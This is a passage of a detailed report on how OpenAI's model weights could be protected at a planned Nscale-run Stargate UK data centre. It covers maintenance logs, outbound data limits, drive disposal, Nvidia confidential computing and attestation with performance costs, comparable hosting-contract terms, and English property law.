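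Nscale starts each new automated process with human approval and gradually removes that step as its confidence grows. When a server is idle, the system can update its firmware without a ticket or an engineer. This makes sense for keeping thousands of machines consistent, but OpenAI would want a say in any firmware change on a server about to receive its weights.

If the staff rota lists only one technician on duty at night, the site can't be following a two-person rule for urgent repairs.

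#### Logged maintenance

Ahner says Nscale permanently records every repair in each machine's history, and that its system directs the technician to the right hall, rack and slot. Nscale designed this to fix faults faster, but it is also a good basis for security. OpenAI's supplier terms go further in one respect, requiring a log that links every privileged action to a named person. They also require suppliers to escort all visitors and record their visits.

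A reviewer could compare the door records with the repair tickets. An entry to the hall with no matching ticket would need an explanation, and so would a firmware change made from a shared account. The logs are much less useful if the administrators they cover can edit them.

#### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a site can limit how much data leaves without slowing normal use. Suppose each copy of the one-terabyte model serves 100 people at once and writes 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second for each person, at about four bytes per token. Each copy then sends out 20 kilobytes of text a second. At that rate, sending out the one terabyte of weights would take about 19 months.

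If 1,000 copies instead share a single limit for the whole site, the combined allowance would be 20 megabytes a second, enough to send out one terabyte in about 14 hours. A limit therefore works much better around each copy, or a small group of copies, than at the edge of the building. Images and video would need a higher allowance, which would weaken the protection.

This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. RAND puts hardware-enforced limits at SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit that would hold even if other defences failed. If the only limit is a software setting that Nscale's network administrators can change, OpenAI doesn't really control it.

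#### Verified disposal

Drives fail, and other customers later use the same GPUs. OpenAI's supplier terms require locked storage for old media, tracked transfers, secure erasure to a recognised standard and certified destruction. At the end of a contract, the supplier must delete or return OpenAI's data, but it may keep backups until they are due for deletion under its own schedule. An encrypted backup of a model could therefore remain at the site for some time after OpenAI left. The backup would be harmless if OpenAI had held the only key and destroyed it.

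Nscale's article on what happens when a customer finishes with a server covers firmware, settings and network performance but doesn't mention wiping drives. That is weak evidence that Nscale skips this step, because the article is about reliability. A proper disposal record would list every drive that entered the hall by serial number and show that it is still in use or has a certificate of destruction. The clearest sign of a problem would be a failed drive returned to its manufacturer under warranty without being erased.

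## Nvidia's role and the protection its hardware offers

Nvidia was to supply the GPUs for Stargate UK, and its newer chips can run a model while keeping the site's operator from reading the weights. With this feature on, Nscale's administrators could have maintained OpenAI's servers but not copied the model through their normal tools. The feature gives much less protection against someone who can open the machines. There is no public evidence that anyone planned to use it for Stargate UK.

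### Supplier, shareholder and cloud partner

At launch, OpenAI expected Nvidia's "most advanced GPUs" but did not say which ones. Nvidia specified the Blackwell Ultra generation, which is sold both in eight-GPU servers and in 72-GPU racks.

The sale would have been a large one for Nvidia. According to the news site Parameter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described 120,000 GPUs for Britain as part of an £11 billion investment, with about 70% going on computing and networking equipment. That share comes to about £64,000 per GPU, or roughly £510 million for the first 8,000 at Stargate UK and £2 billion for all 31,000. Nvidia would not have received all of this, because other companies make some of the equipment.

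Nvidia also helped finance the buyer, Nscale. After joining Nscale's $1.1 billion round in September 2025, it backed a further $433 million that Nscale (2025) announced on 1 October. This was a SAFE, an agreement in which investors pay now for shares they receive later. Nscale's $2 billion round of March 2026 included the $433 million, so the three announcements total $3.1 billion, not $3.5 billion.

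Nvidia's share of that money is less certain. Parameter reports that Huang announced a £500 million equity investment in Nscale in September 2025, but it's unclear how much of this went into each round. At the $14.6 billion valuation that Capital Brief reported in March 2026, £500 million would buy a little under 5% of the company. Nvidia probably paid less per share in the earlier rounds, so it might own more. Nscale's American prospectus has to list shareholders who hold more than 5%, so it should show Nvidia's stake if it is above that level.

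The third connection is Nscale's plan to deploy 4,600 GPUs with Nvidia's DGX Cloud, partly for a marketplace where developers can rent them. Nscale did not say whether Nvidia would rent the machines itself or who would administer them.

These roles would have given Nvidia very different kinds of access:

- **Shareholder:** none. An investor might get a board seat or confidential accounts, but neither lets its staff log in to a customer's server.
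- **DGX Cloud partner:** possibly some access to the 4,600 GPUs, which Nscale counted separately from Stargate UK. Nvidia staff could have reached OpenAI's servers this way only if the two groups shared administrator accounts or a management network. Nscale manages its physical machines through a shared system, so OpenAI would have needed to check.
- **Supplier:** no automatic access for staff, but Nvidia's software would have been on every machine. Nvidia writes and signs the GPU firmware, and it writes the driver that connects the GPU to the rest of the server. A malicious or badly flawed update could expose weights. Nvidia's engineers might also see a server during a difficult repair if OpenAI or Nscale let them in.

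Nvidia's role as supplier therefore matters most for the weights, although its investment in Nscale gets more attention.

### How the chips keep the operator out

Confidential computing runs the model in a protected environment that the machine's administrators can't see inside, even after the server has decrypted the weights.

The protection starts with the server's main processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies an Intel or AMD processor that can create a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's software never has. The GPU then starts in a confidential mode and becomes part of the same protected environment.

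In the usual design, data travelling between the two chips passes through a staging area called a bounce buffer, which the operator can read. The sender encrypts the data first, so the operator sees only its scrambled form. Each message also carries a tag that exposes tampering, and both ends count the messages so that an attacker can't pass off a recorded message as new.

A large model also needs fast links between GPUs. Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, leaves those links unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode, while Blackwell encrypts them. This is an improvement for a site like Cobalt Park, where every copy of a large model would have been spread over several GPUs.

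Confidential mode also limits the server's management controller, which operators use to control the server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU blocks the controller's routes to customer data and leaves it only general information about the card's health. The GPU also disables a hardware debugging port. Nscale could still have seen that a GPU was failing, but its automated repair system would have had less information about why.

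### One key release, step by step

OpenAI could rely on this protection only with evidence that it was on, which attestation provides. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU uses it to sign a report on its identity and configuration. The main processor signs its own report. OpenAI would release the key that decrypts the weights only after someone had checked both reports.

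The table applies NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* to a server that Nscale runs for OpenAI.

| Step | What happens | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | OpenAI signs its software, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key | OpenAI, to write software that doesn't leak the weights |
| 2. Start | Nscale sets up the firmware, turns on confidential mode and starts OpenAI's software | Nscale, to get the server running; the later check should catch a wrong setup |
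| 3. Challenge | A verifier sends a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old report | Whoever runs the verifier |
| 4. Report | The processor and GPUs sign evidence that includes the number | Intel or AMD for the processor, Nvidia for the GPUs |
| 5. Check | The verifier compares the evidence with approved values | Whoever runs the verifier, and the chip makers for the values they publish |
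| 6. Release | A key broker confirms the server's identity and the result, then sends the key through an encrypted channel | Whoever administers the broker |
| 7. Load | The server decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and starts answering requests | The chip makers, to keep the operator out; OpenAI, for its own software |

Nscale's role is small if everything works. If it started the wrong software or left confidential mode off, or if a server's firmware changed without approval, the server would fail the check and never receive the key. OpenAI and Nscale would therefore have had to agree on Nscale's automatic updates in advance, or updated servers would have failed the check.

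Nvidia and the processor maker are much harder to do without. Intel describes a combined system with two independent verifiers, its own for the processor and Nvidia's for the GPU. OpenAI could run the checks itself using Trustee, a package documented by Nvidia that by default does not release a key without valid evidence. But OpenAI would still depend on the chip makers' signing keys and their lists of good firmware. If Nvidia signed and approved malicious firmware, a GPU running it would pass the checks.

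Nvidia would be vouching for machines it had sold to Nscale, a company it partly owns, which may look awkward. But OpenAI already has to trust Nvidia's firmware on every Nvidia GPU it uses, with or without attestation. The investment gives Nvidia a reason to want Nscale to succeed, but a leak of OpenAI's weights through Nvidia's firmware would cost Nvidia far more than its stake is worth.

The key broker's location is a more practical concern. Nvidia's flow puts the key-management system on the premises, which suits a company running a vendor's model in its own data centre. At Cobalt Park, that layout could have given Nscale control of the keys unless OpenAI ran the system itself.

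The check also typically happens only once, at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. After the GPU loads its firmware, it blocks changes until the next reset, so the firmware can't be quietly updated while the server is running. But a copy of the model might stay in memory for weeks, and discovering a flaw during that time would not stop the model from running. OpenAI could address this by regularly restarting servers and repeating the check.

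### What it costs in speed

The most detailed measurements on Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They ran the same work on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off. Turning it on reduced the output of well-tuned systems by about 1–3%, and that of standard software on a single GPU by 34–39%.

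The large performance losses came mainly from delays in sending instructions to the GPU, not from the encryption itself. A server sends its GPU many small instructions for each piece of text, and each one took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long when the software sent the instructions separately, but only 4% longer when it bundled them all together. Even on a tuned eight-GPU system, short answers to longer prompts still had a fairly large performance loss of about 14%.

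Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting small performance losses. Nvidia certainly has such an interest, but its own tests showed slightly larger losses. On a B300 server, the eight-GPU form of Blackwell Ultra, it measured losses of 1–7.5% across 14 settings, averaging about 4%. Nvidia advertises "98% of performance", but only two of the 14 settings reached that level.

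*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown on one H100, an older GPU. Total output fell by about 15% for a small model and 17.5% for a larger one. The paper gives these figures as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the drop by the slower figure. The wait for the first word of an answer rose by 22% and 28%. The paper does not identify the cause, so the difference from the Blackwell results could come from the chip, the software or both.

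Confidential computing slows a server most when the server keeps changing models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an H100 that had to swap models in and out got through 45–70% more work in ordinary mode than in confidential mode, which means that confidential mode reduced its output by 31–41%. The next table converts these results into GPUs for the first phase of Stargate UK.

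| Measurement | Output lost | Equivalent out of 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, tuned | about 1–3% | 80–240 |
| NVIDIA, B300 | 1–7.5% | 80–600 |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | 15–17.5% | 1,200–1,400 |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, H100, swapping models | 31–41% | 2,500–3,300 |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, standard software | 34–39% | 2,750–3,100 |

Nvidia's average loss of 4% is probably the best guide, since it comes from the GPU type planned for Stargate UK. At that rate, protecting the weights would have wasted about £20 million of the £510 million in equipment. That is a modest price, although OpenAI would have had to tune its own serving software to keep the loss that low.

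Loading would also have been slower, but this hardly matters for a model that stays loaded. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second, down from 51.6. At those speeds, eight GPUs loading a one-terabyte model together would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4.

### Whether it works for whole racks

The figures for Blackwell Ultra come from an eight-GPU server with Intel processors. Nvidia also sells the same GPUs in the GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 of them to 36 of Nvidia's own Grace processors. It's unclear whether confidential computing works fully on that rack.

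Several pieces of evidence suggest that the GB300 rack doesn't support confidential computing. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container system list the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, all with Intel or AMD processors, and no Grace racks. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* says that Grace doesn't support Arm's standard for confidential computing because Nvidia fixed the chip's design before Arm had finished the standard. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Nvidia called its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", which implies that the GB300 rack doesn't offer the same protection.

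Two sources suggest otherwise. In another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, someone asked whether the lack of support on a small desktop machine applied to all Grace Blackwell chips, and was told that it applied only to that machine. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, presents the GB300 rack as a confidential computing product. Neither source is as reliable as a list of tested configurations, but support changes quickly, and some of the rack's protection might work even if the rest does not.

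Nscale's chip counts are a small clue to what it was planning. Loughton's 23,040 GPUs would fill exactly 320 racks of 72. The 8,000 GPUs for Stargate UK would not fill a whole number of these racks, but they would fill 1,000 eight-GPU servers. Because 8,000 is a round number, though, this doesn't prove much.

OpenAI might not have needed protection across a whole rack. Supermicro lists 288 gigabytes of memory for each Blackwell Ultra GPU, so a server with eight has about 2.3 terabytes. A one-terabyte model would fit inside a single protected server. Racks can be better for very large models, however, and spreading a model over several servers would send data across the network between them. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that traffic, but they expect it to be harder to handle in confidential mode.

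If the project restarted now, "most advanced GPUs" could mean Vera Rubin, and the problem with racks might disappear. Anyone assessing a new plan would need to know the exact server model and processor, because they can't tell from the name of the GPU generation whether the protection is available.

### The limits of physical protection

Academic researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections, including those of the Intel and AMD processors that Nvidia's design relies on. The makers generally reply that their products are not designed to stop such attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for Nvidia, say the aim is to stop "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens in on the connections between chips, but not "sophisticated" ones. Nvidia's threat model for confidential virtual machines excludes physical attacks altogether.

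This is a reasonable position for a large cloud company that guards its own data halls and worries mostly about remote access. It is less reassuring when one company's weights are on another company's machines, because the operator's technicians have physical access to them.

An attack on one server could also affect others. The release of the key to the weights depends on secret signing keys inside the chips. Someone who extracted a signing key might be able to make an unprotected machine look protected, and OpenAI's system could send that machine the key to the weights. OpenAI could reduce this risk by accepting reports only from machines in its own inventory, so that signing keys taken from chips elsewhere would not work, but this wouldn't help if the attacker had tampered with a machine in the inventory.

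### What would change at a site run by Nscale

Confidential computing would have restricted Nscale's remote administrators the most. They would normally control the software beneath OpenAI's, which could let them read the weights from memory or take the keys from a running server. Confidential mode prevents both, at least with an administrator's normal tools. It also protects users' questions and the replies while the server is processing them, which might matter more to a bank or a hospital than protecting the weights.

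Nscale's usual service would have needed some changes, because it gives customers whole servers without a virtual machine. NVIDIA now documents an arrangement for AI labs on dedicated machines, in which the lab controls all the software on the host and the infrastructure owner is outside the protected boundary. This is close to the dedicated servers that "offtake" most likely meant. The arrangement would protect the weights from Nscale's staff but not from a dishonest OpenAI employee, because OpenAI's own administrators would still be trusted.

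The hardware protection would help much less with a managed cloud. If Nscale wrote and ran the software that served the model, that software would be inside the protected environment, along with anything Nscale had built into it to copy the weights.

Nscale would have kept complete control over whether the service ran, because it could turn off the power, cut the network or refuse to start a server. A British hospital using the model would therefore have depended on Nscale to keep it running, however well OpenAI had protected the weights.

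Some routes to the weights would have remained. A bug in OpenAI's software could have leaked them through the normal connection to users, and a dishonest administrator of the key system could have released the key to the wrong machine. Nvidia's threat model also excludes side channels, in which an attacker works out secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Limits on outgoing data would still have been necessary, as would two-person access and maintenance logs. The last two would have become the main defence against a technician with tools.

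OpenAI argued in 2024 for keeping weights encrypted until they reached an authorised GPU, so it might well have asked for similar protection at Cobalt Park. But the launch announcements from OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia don't mention confidential computing or attestation, and no later public document shows that the companies agreed to use either for Stargate UK.

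## What a hosting contract would have to say

Hardware protection can't make an operator wipe a drive or report a break-in, so OpenAI would also have depended on its contract with Nscale. No such contract is public, but there is a public contract between OpenAI and another operator. That contract protects weights fairly well while the service is running, but less clearly after the operator cuts off the service.

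### The comparable documents

The closest match is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which CoreWeave filed with the American securities regulator. Sam Altman signed it on 7 May 2025, and CoreWeave's chief executive signed a day later. New York law governs it. CoreWeave provides servers that only OpenAI uses, which is most likely what "offtake" meant at Cobalt Park. The main text does not give OpenAI possession of a room or a building.

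CoreWeave withheld many details from the public copy, including most deadlines, the liability caps and the names of approved subcontractors. The filing also omits the text of the exhibit on security standards. A CoreWeave loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha cites an earlier agreement between the two companies, from 7 March 2025.

Nscale's *Acceptable Use Policy* is undated and has no governing-law clause, although it bans anything illegal under UK law. It covers customer conduct but not fees, liability or deleting data when the contract ends, so it could be only one part of a customer's contract. OpenAI would have negotiated its own terms, but Nscale might have started with terms like these.

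The exhibits to Nscale's prospectus are the best place to look for its real terms with large customers. Nscale filed the prospectus publicly on 18 September 2026 and amended it on 12 November. The prospectus itself is a description for investors and has no governing law as a hosting contract would, but American rules generally require a company to attach its most important contracts. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, for example, is public as an exhibit to a filing, though a contract for 8,000 GPUs might be too small for Nscale to have to attach.

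CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI treats even its own existence as confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to disclose the terms in a filing. Nscale could have signed a Stargate UK contract with a similar clause and not been free to announce it, so the lack of a public contract is weak evidence that none existed.

### Ownership and staff access

The published CoreWeave text does not mention weights. They would count as "Processed Customer Data", which includes any file that OpenAI uploads to or stores on CoreWeave's servers. OpenAI remains the sole owner of this data, and CoreWeave gets a copyright licence only for what it needs to provide the service. CoreWeave would be allowed to store the weights but not to run the model for its own purposes.

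CoreWeave may not access the data except as far as the law requires. There is no exception for maintenance, even though its staff do the hands-on repairs, so a technician may replace a failed GPU but may not read the drive next to it. This is a good rule for weights because OpenAI would not have to prove that a technician who read them had a bad motive.

Nscale's policy is looser and allows the company to monitor its platform and how customers use it, within the law, to check that they are following the policy. That is reasonable for a company renting machines to customers it doesn't know, but monitoring inside OpenAI's servers could expose the weights.

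OpenAI would also have needed to make sure its own clauses took priority. In the CoreWeave agreement, the exhibits take priority over the main text, and CoreWeave's acceptable use policy is one of the exhibits. If a Nscale contract ranked its documents the same way, Nscale's monitoring rule could override a strict ban on access. Nscale can also change its policy at any time, while the CoreWeave agreement refers to a fixed version of CoreWeave's policy.

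### Subcontractors and site owners

CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval before it subcontracts any important part of the service, unless the work goes to a company in its own group. CoreWeave is liable for its subcontractors' mistakes as if they were its own.

It's less clear whether this would cover a landlord. If Nscale had rented space from Stellium, with Stellium providing the power, cooling and guards, Stellium would probably have been a subcontractor. A landlord that only rented out an empty shell might not have been one, even if it kept keys to the building. The distinction would matter in practice because Nscale already uses other companies' buildings.

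The answer would also affect whether OpenAI heard about a break-in. Under the CoreWeave agreement, an intrusion at a subcontractor's facility counts as a security incident if the facility is associated with OpenAI's confidential information, even if nobody reached that information. An intrusion at CoreWeave's own building counts only if someone lost, disclosed or accessed the information. A contract for Cobalt Park should treat any unauthorised entry to the server hall as an incident, whoever owns the building.

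### Security standards, audit and breaches

CoreWeave has to protect OpenAI's data at least as well as its own and keep up with the usual standards for cloud companies. If OpenAI later wants stricter security, it has to request a new feature and pay the cost plus a margin. CoreWeave may refuse if the request is technically or commercially impracticable. Many of RAND's measures for SL4 go well beyond ordinary cloud security, so OpenAI would have done better to write them into an Nscale contract before signing, when it could still choose another host.

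The main text gives OpenAI a right to information about CoreWeave's security but no right to inspect the building, though the missing exhibit may grant one. OpenAI can test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them, but it must give CoreWeave the results and take reasonable care not to cause an incident. Nscale's policy bans such tests without its written consent.

After a security incident, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI "without undue delay" and within a time limit that the public copy omits. It must also preserve the records and help investigate. If OpenAI discovers an incident, it must notify CoreWeave within 72 hours.

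These duties might end before the data is deleted. The agreement lists clauses that continue after it ends, including the ban on access, the duty to delete data and the confidentiality terms. The security and breach-notice clauses are not on the list. They might survive anyway, because the list is not exhaustive, but OpenAI would want that settled in advance in case someone steals an unwiped drive after the agreement ends.

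### Government demands

CoreWeave may access or disclose OpenAI's data if a law, a court or a regulator compels it to. Under one clause, CoreWeave must first notify OpenAI in writing and give it reasonable help in seeking a court order to keep the data confidential. The general confidentiality clause requires only reasonable efforts to give notice where the law allows it. Both clauses could apply to a demand for weights, so the contract should specify which takes priority.

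CoreWeave's terms also allow it to suspend the service to obey a binding demand from a regulator with authority over any company in its group. Nscale has projects in Norway, Portugal and the United States, so the same wording in its contract could allow it to suspend a service in Tyneside to obey a foreign regulator.

Nscale's policy goes much further. If Nscale decides in good faith that a user has broken the policy, it may give user data to the authorities where this is "legally permitted or required". The law often permits disclosure without requiring it, so Nscale might not need a court order.

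### A change of owner

If an OpenAI rival bought the operator, the rival's managers would control the staff who maintain OpenAI's servers. Under the CoreWeave agreement, either side may transfer the whole contract without consent in a merger or a sale of most of its business. OpenAI seems to have some right to object to a change of control, because the agreement bars it from unreasonably withholding consent, but the public copy is missing the passage just before that.

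Control means more than 50% of the votes, which is a high threshold for an operator like Nscale. According to Dina, Nvidia committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September 2026. That financing can later turn into shares, so Nvidia could gain a lot of influence over Nscale without triggering the clause. A large customer that bought a minority stake could do the same.

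### Liability caps

The CoreWeave agreement has a general liability cap and a separate one for breaches of the security standards. Liability for breach of confidentiality, gross negligence or wilful misconduct has no cap.

If a thief stole the weights because the operator had secured its network badly, OpenAI would probably call this a breach of confidentiality, since CoreWeave has to protect confidential information as carefully as its own most important secrets. CoreWeave would probably call it a breach of the security standards. The difference could be worth billions of dollars, because liability for a breach of the security standards is capped and OpenAI usually couldn't claim lost revenue.

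Unlimited liability is also worth only what the operator can pay. Nscale was already heavily in debt when it warned in its November filing, as Dina reports, "We will require additional capital to fund our business." It might not have been able to compensate OpenAI for the loss of its best model, however the contract was worded.

### An unpaid bill

Suppose Nscale had copied the CoreWeave terms for the first 8,000 GPUs. Based on the earlier estimate of £140 million a year, buildings and hardware would cost about £12 million a month before electricity and profit. Suppose OpenAI then received a £12 million bill, disputed £3 million because of outages, and paid nothing.

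Nscale could not suspend the service over the £3 million if OpenAI disputed it in good faith. It could suspend over the other £9 million, after sending a notice and waiting for a period that the public copy omits. OpenAI could not reduce the £9 million by any amount Nscale owed it.

Suspension would be expensive for Nscale too. OpenAI wouldn't pay for services it didn't receive, so Nscale would lose about £12 million a month in fees while still paying for the building and its loans.

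OpenAI would still own the weights on the drives, and Nscale still could not read or copy them. The published terms don't let the operator keep the weights as security for the debt. But OpenAI would have no right under those terms to enter the site or log in to delete its copies during the suspension. The only remedy it could use remotely would be to destroy the encryption keys, if it alone held them.

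If Nscale blocked OpenAI's access but left the servers on, OpenAI could not shut them down itself. Destroying the keys would not clear GPU memory. The security exhibit apparently lets OpenAI request a suspension, which might include a shutdown, but the details are not public. OpenAI's simplest solution would be to pay the £9 million and argue about the rest later.

If OpenAI still didn't pay, Nscale could terminate the contract, but would then have to keep providing the service for a transition period, with at least two weeks' notice of the end date. After a termination for non-payment, this duty depends on a condition missing from the public copy, perhaps payment in advance. OpenAI could use the transition period to move its service and wipe the drives.

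Nscale could then sell the servers or set them up for another customer. It would have to remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before selling or transferring them. This duty does not expressly cover servers that Nscale kept for a new customer or stored unsold. A general promise of "zero retention" should cover those servers, but how it works depends on the security exhibit.

Both companies would also have a reason to sell the servers quickly, because Nscale would have to make its best efforts to sell them and the proceeds would reduce what OpenAI owed. OpenAI should therefore insist on proof, before any server leaves the building, that Nscale has wiped or destroyed every drive in it.

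Nscale's lenders could also complicate deletion. In August 2026, Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion of secured loans for two American sites, mainly to pay for GPUs and related equipment, including storage. If Nscale financed British servers in the same way and failed to repay, a lender might seize the drives. The lender would not have signed OpenAI's contract, so OpenAI would want the lender to promise separately to allow deletion before taking the drives.

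A dispute over conduct could put OpenAI in a worse position than an unpaid bill. Nscale's policy applies to its customers' end users, which here would include people using ChatGPT. If one of them ran a phishing campaign, Nscale could in principle suspend OpenAI's whole service, even if OpenAI had not allowed the campaign. The policy doesn't require Nscale to give notice or time to fix the problem. CoreWeave, by contrast, cannot suspend or terminate OpenAI's service for misuse by OpenAI's users, and can only seek compensation.

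### Clauses to ask for

Some of the weak wording below comes from the two companies' documents, and the rest is typical of standard terms.

| Matter | What the contract should provide | Weak wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the weights and every copy, and the operator can't keep them because of a debt | "Customer content", with no definition |
| Staff access | No reading or copying of weights, including during maintenance | Access "as needed to provide the services" |
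| Subcontractors and site owners | A list of every company with access to the hall, and OpenAI's approval for changes | The operator "may use third parties" |
| Security and audit | Named measures, with rights to inspect the site and test the systems | "Industry-standard security" |
| Breach notice | A limit in hours that covers break-ins and lasts until the final drive is gone | "Without undue delay", with no limit |
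| Government demands | Notice before disclosure unless the law forbids it, and help in challenging the demand | Disclosure where "legally permitted" |
| Change of owner | A right to leave if a rival gains control or a large minority stake | Free transfer in any merger |
| Suspension | Notice, time to pay, and a way for OpenAI to shut down servers and delete copies throughout | Suspension at the operator's "good faith discretion" |
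| Return and deletion | A deadline and a certificate for each drive, including failed, reused and mortgaged ones | The operator will "remove" data, with no method or date |
| Liability | Theft of weights counts as a breach of confidentiality, with insurance behind the promise | One cap for everything, based on a year's fees |
| Conflicting terms | The negotiated clauses override the operator's standard policies | Policies that the operator may change "at any time" |

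## How English law treats weights held on another company's servers

If OpenAI's weights had been on Nscale's servers, OpenAI could have asked an English court to stop anyone from using or disclosing them. It could not have reclaimed them as goods, because English law does not treat information as something that can be owned like a server. Its best protection would have been the law of confidence, which applies to anyone who knows the weights are secret but is of little use once they are on the internet. Serving a model from Britain rather than from abroad also adds a copyright risk.

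### Owning a server and owning what is on it

English law has traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects such as drives, and things in action, which are rights that their holders can enforce only through the courts, such as debts. Weights fit neither description. If OpenAI copied its weights onto a drive that Nscale owned, Nscale would gain no rights in the weights and OpenAI would gain no rights in the drive.

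This matters because owners of physical things have the strongest remedies. Anyone who deals with another person's goods as if they were his own commits the tort of conversion, even if he acts honestly. Under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, a court can order him to return them.

In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords refused to extend conversion to intangible things. In 1992 a creditor had appointed receivers to run OBG, a pipe-laying company, without the right to do so. The receivers believed in good faith that their appointment was valid, and they settled OBG's claims against a water company for £400,000. The trial judge valued OBG's overall loss at about £1.85 million, mostly because he thought those claims had been worth far more. The receivers accepted that they had converted OBG's equipment. OBG argued that they had converted its contracts too.

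In his speech, available on the free legal database BAILII, Lord Hoffmann thought this would be an "extraordinary step". Conversion is a tort of strict liability. He cited merchants who bought cotton in good faith through a Liverpool broker and had to pay for it again. Parliament had softened the rule for some honest defendants, but only for physical goods, and he inferred that it had never imagined the tort applying to anything else. He also rejected an American decision that a registrar could be liable for converting an internet domain name. He accepted that a domain name might be property, but not that the registrar should be strictly liable.

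Two of the five judges disagreed. Shaw's *Conversion of Intangible Property* describes the minority as relying on principle, the tort's history and developments in other countries. The Supreme Court could adopt the minority's view, but lower courts have to follow the majority.

Under one exception, a person who takes someone else's cheque can be liable for the amount written on it, not just the value of the paper. OpenAI could have argued that a drive full of weights is like a cheque, a cheap object with something very valuable on it. But *Economic tort (2)* (Mitchell 2007) explains that the intangible right must be closely connected with a physical object, and that the defendant must have usurped the claimant's ownership of that object. The second requirement would have been a problem for OpenAI, because it would not have owned Nscale's drives.

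OpenAI could have improved its legal position fairly cheaply by buying the drives that held its weights, even if it rented the GPUs. A site needs very few stored copies of a model, so a few dozen drives might have been enough. OpenAI could then have sued for the return of the drives as goods, with the weights still on them.

### Keeping the weights over an unpaid bill

A mechanic who has repaired a car can keep it until the customer pays, under a right called a possessory lien. CMS's *Tangible vs intangible* gives this example and that of a dry cleaner. A host with an unpaid bill might want to keep a customer's data in the same way.

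In *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014), the Court of Appeal ruled that a company could not withhold a customer's data until it was paid. Your Response managed a subscriber database for Datateam, a magazine publisher. During a dispute over fees, Your Response refused to give Datateam access to the database until it paid. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, Lord Justice Moore-Bick held that Your Response had no right to withhold a copy and had broken its own contract by doing so.

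Your Response had pointed out that storing data physically changes the equipment. According to a summary on Mondaq, the court accepted this but did not think it turned the information into an object that anyone could possess. A company can control information in practice, for example by setting a password, without having physical control of it.

So Nscale could not have claimed a lien over the weights. But this is less useful to OpenAI than it was to Datateam, which needed its subscriber list back. OpenAI would always have had its own copy in America. It would have needed Nscale to delete the copy on Nscale's servers, and the absence of a lien would not have obliged Nscale to do that. Nscale also would not have needed a lien to keep the drives, since it owned them.

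Buying the hardware would have had a small drawback. A server is a physical object, so if Nscale had repaired one for OpenAI and not been paid, it might have claimed a lien over the server. The contract should exclude such a lien.

The same cases affect how a contract should describe ownership. SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* warns that a clause giving one party ownership of information may be meaningless. An ownership clause like the one in CoreWeave's contract would still have been worth having as a promise between OpenAI and Nscale, but it could not have created a property right against a lender or landlord who never signed it. Most of OpenAI's protection would have come from the bans on reading, copying and keeping the weights.

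### What the 2025 Act changes

The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* changed the law of personal property on 2 December 2025, while Stargate UK was still active. The Act closely follows the Law Commission's recommendations, according to the commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*. Yang (2025), in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, points out that it has only one substantive provision. Under section 1, a thing can be the object of property rights even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. The Act applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

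This removes one objection to treating weights as property, but judges still have to decide which digital things qualify. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) lists the characteristics they have traditionally looked for: the thing should be definable, identifiable, transferable and reasonably permanent. Someone must also be able to control it exclusively, and it must be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it limits other people's.

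Weights fit most of this list well. A weights file has exact contents that anyone can check against a digital fingerprint, it lasts as long as someone stores it, and OpenAI can control it exclusively while it stays secret.

Model weights almost certainly fail the last test, because a thing is rivalrous only if one person's use of it prevents another's. (The European Audiovisual Observatory explains the word differently, as meaning that people want the thing.) When a thief transfers someone's bitcoin, the victim no longer has it. If a thief copied OpenAI's weights, OpenAI would lose secrecy and perhaps a lot of money, but it would still have the weights, and its model would work exactly as before.

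OpenAI could argue that the valuable thing is exclusive control of the weights, which two people can't both have. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply to any trade secret, and the English courts have long declined to treat secrets as property. Even if a judge accepted it, *OBG v Allan* would still limit conversion to goods, and the Act does not mention conversion.

### Confidence and trade secrets

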